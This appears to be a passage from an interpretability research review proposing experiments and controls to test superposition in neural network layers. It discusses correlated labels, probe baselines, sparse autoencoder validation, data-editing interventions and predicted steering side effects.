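Correlated labels can make a layer appear to store far more features than it does. For example, if 2,000 labels exclude one another, as "the current word is *dog*" and "the current word is *cat*" do, a suitable readout could recover all of them from eleven perpendicular on/off features, because eleven on/off values can distinguish 2,048 cases.

One can check whether the labels depend on each other before looking at the network, by scaling them to equal variance and finding their principal components. If 512 components capture 95% of the variance, a layer that stores only those components along perpendicular directions allows a linear readout with an average $R^2$ of 0.95. Dependence can also be nonlinear, so one can also test how well a flexible model predicts each label from the others. The readout should then be tested on passages where features that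 usually occur together do not, such as ones that mention Christmas but not December.

Surface cues can also inflate scores. Shi and colleagues recount that in Karvonen and colleagues' chess experiments, an early layer seemed to encode much of the board, with a reconstruction score of 0.52. The score fell to 0.01 when the researchers excluded pieces on their starting squares. Probes on a randomly initialised network also scored 0.89 on castling rights, which correlate with the number of moves played.

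Shi and colleagues found no equivalent of this masking test in the benchmarks for language models. Ait Hou and Hwa's comparison of words and meanings could provide one. A readout for "riverside" should not respond to "bank" when it means a lender, and should work for synonyms absent from its training data. A list of 2,000 features would need test cases like these for every label, which is laborious but not conceptually difficult.

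The labels must also come from outside the network. If an MLP computes 2,048 neuron values from a 512-dimensional input, a matrix followed by the activation function recovers all 2,048 perfectly from that input, whether or not the network has learned anything. Labels taken from SAE latents have the same problem. Bereska and colleagues assume that an SAE has recovered the features when they compute their effective feature count, so the count can't independently test whether those features exist.

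### What a low count would mean

Finding 400 readable features in 512 dimensions wouldn't show that the packing degree is below one. Another readout might recover more of the listed features, and the list might omit most of the layer's features.

*Sparse Transformer* includes a good example of a failure to recover vectors that are known to be present. Each MLP layer's output is a sum of at most eight of 8,192 known vectors in 256 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on these outputs with the right number of latents and the right sparsity. Its normalised reconstruction error was only 0.038, but the average cosine between a true vector and the closest latent direction was 0.465, compared with about 0.24 for random directions. A *transcoder*, which predicts the layer's output from its input, did better, at 0.709.

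This model would be well suited to the missing measurement of packing degree because its neuron values are known, many of its neurons have a clear meaning, and it has 32 neurons per output dimension. However, Korznikov and colleagues' recovery scores compare directions and don't measure how accurately the values can be read from the output.

To show that the packing degree is below one, a researcher would have to prove an upper bound that holds for every permitted readout. Counting bits rarely gives such a bound. For example, specifying which ten of 2,000 features are on takes about 88 bits, and 512 coordinates supply 512 bits even if each can only be read as high or low. The strong form is therefore much easier to confirm for a given list than to refute. Even a confirmed count would not show whether later layers use the features.

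### Change which features occur together

If correlations determine how features overlap, changing the correlations in the training data should change the overlaps. The researcher picks some pairs of features, changes how often they occur together without changing how often each occurs, and retrains the network.

The simplest case is a linear autoencoder with two equally variable features and one dimension. The best solution gives

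$$W^\top W = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{or}\quad \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

depending on whether the features are positively or negatively correlated. Reversing the correlation should therefore move their inner product from 0.5 to −0.5. For a larger linear autoencoder, one can calculate every inner product from the edited data before training begins.

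Prieto and colleagues' word autoencoder would suit this experiment because its 1.6 million training examples are lists of words, which are easy to edit. One could move "Christmas" from examples that contain "December" to examples without it, and edit an equal number of unrelated pairs as a control.

Running the experiment at several widths would separate the explanations. If a shortage of dimensions causes the overlap, the overlap should follow the correlations between features in a narrow layer and disappear when the layer has enough dimensions for every feature. If features share neurons by accident, which features share a neuron should depend mainly on the random seed. Perpendicular features should stay perpendicular after the edit, however mixed the neurons look. Weight decay has to stay fixed throughout, because in Prieto and colleagues' networks, clusters of related words became weaker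 as the width rose from 200 to 800 but came back when the researchers added weight decay.

Most of the existing evidence comes from observing correlations, not changing them. Karkada and colleagues came closest to an intervention when they deleted sentences that name two months. The circle of months remained, so an edit that targets only direct co-occurrence may be too weak.

Korznikov and colleagues report that original neurons that often fire together correspond to similar sets of neurons in the imitator. The distance between two neurons' sets, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.29 for such pairs and 0.44 for pairs that tend not to fire together. But they found each set by averaging the imitator's activations over inputs where the original neuron fires. Two neurons that fire on the same inputs will have similar averages even if the imitator stores them separately. Comparing weights, or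 activations on inputs where only one of the two neurons fires, would avoid this problem.

In a full language model, the effect of editing the training data is hard to interpret. A model that never reads about Christmas in December may learn a different concept of Christmas, and its feature directions could move for that reason. Even a clear result would show only what controls the overlap between feature directions, not how many features the layer holds.

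### Predict side effects before measuring them

The last experiment tests whether overlap between features affects the network. Researchers use one set of texts to estimate the direction $w_i$ of each feature $i$ and the vector $v_j$ with which later layers read each feature $j$. They record the predicted side effect $\alpha\langle v_j, w_i\rangle$, including its sign, for every pair of features, then intervene on new texts to test the predictions.

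If later layers read overlapping features in this way, a plot of measured against predicted side effects should be a straight line with a slope of 1. If the features are perpendicular and later layers read each along its own direction, the predicted side effects are all zero. Any side effects measured in that case would come from later computation and shouldn't depend on small errors in the estimated angles.

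The experiment has to be fairly large because, for random directions in 512 dimensions, a typical side effect is about 0.044 times the size of the intervention. If the intervention has strength 1 and each measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, estimating the slope with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 13,000 interventions. An experiment on a few dozen pairs would mostly measure noise unless the researcher chose pairs with unusually large overlaps.

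Random vectors with the same cosines to the target are again an essential control, and the researcher should fix several intervention strengths in advance.

The predictions should also use the part of the activation that affects the output. Shi and colleagues report that a component with 6 to 7% of a concept vector's variance had most of the effect. Swapping that component put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped everything else.

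Predicting the effects of interventions has proved difficult so far. Shi and colleagues describe a May 2026 test by Anthropic in which a language model had to guess which of three to five similar latents would steer a prompt. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5, the correct latent's average rank was 0.457 when the model saw only the texts that activate each latent most. Adding information about the latents' connections to later layers improved this to 0.381. The test covered only ten groups of latents and didn't use angles between features.

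An experiment could also change the angles between an SAE's directions. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalizes the squared inner products between these directions to make interventions more isolated. Unit-length directions can't all be perpendicular when there are more latents than dimensions, but one could train dictionaries with different penalties and check whether side effects fall by the predicted amounts. The penalty changes only the dictionary, not how the network stores its features, and side effects of any size can't establish the strong form without a count of features.

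### What an SAE study should include

An SAE can be useful in several of these designs, but its latents are only candidate features. A study that uses them as evidence for superposition needs at least the following.

| Requirement | Question it answers | Done so far |
|---|---|---|
| A random network | Does the result depend on what the network learned? | Heap and colleagues for text, Karvonen and colleagues for chess |
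| Frozen random directions | Does it depend on the directions the SAE learned? | The *Sanity Checks* study for two language models, Makelov and colleagues for a known circuit |
| Rotated perpendicular features | Does the SAE report superposition where there is none? | Missing from all of these studies |
| Several seeds | Would another run give the same answer? | Bal for toy models, Paulo and Belrose for language models |
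| A causal test | Does the network use the latents? | Makelov and colleagues for a known circuit, Bal mostly for toy models |

Heap and colleagues found that networks with random weights on the same scale as the trained ones resembled trained networks more closely than freshly initialised networks did, so the rescaled networks are the stricter control. They also tested the rescaled networks with and without the trained input vectors, which helps to show how much of a result comes from the vocabulary alone.

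Barez and colleagues note that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even without superposition, so the missing control, a case with no superposition, is important. *Sparse Transformer* could supply data with realistic correlations for this control. Before an MLP layer writes to the residual stream, each of its 8,192 neurons has its own axis. If we treat these neurons as the features, a random rotation would make every coordinate polysemantic while keeping the features perpendicular. The layer's output contains the same features compressed into 256 dimensions. A score meant to detect superposition should be low for the rotated neurons and high for the output.

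Repeating runs matters for evaluation as well as training. Shi and colleagues report that in Chanin's audit of SAE benchmarks, re-evaluating the same SAE with new seeds changed some probing scores by only 0.2% but another score by 23%. Bal found that results can differ even with a fixed seed. A poorly trained SAE recovered 18 features on Linux and 19 on Windows because tiny rounding differences pushed one feature over the threshold.

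A study that reports a feature count should also vary the dictionary size. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 method that splits a network's weights into components instead of splitting its activations into latents. In a language model with 67 million parameters, the number of active components stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the number allowed varied eightfold, while the number of active latents in transcoders for the same model grew with dictionary size. Weight components aren't features of a single layer, so their number isn't a packing degree, but a feature count should be similarly stable.

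An experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025), described by Shi and colleagues, is a good template for the causal test. Marks and colleagues started with a classifier that had learned to use gender to identify people's professions. A person read the descriptions of 67 latents in Pythia-70M and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, while switching off 55 random latents left it at 24.4%. The chosen latents clearly affected the classifier's predictions, but perpendicular latents could have had the same effect, so a causal test like this one has to be run alongside a count of readable features.
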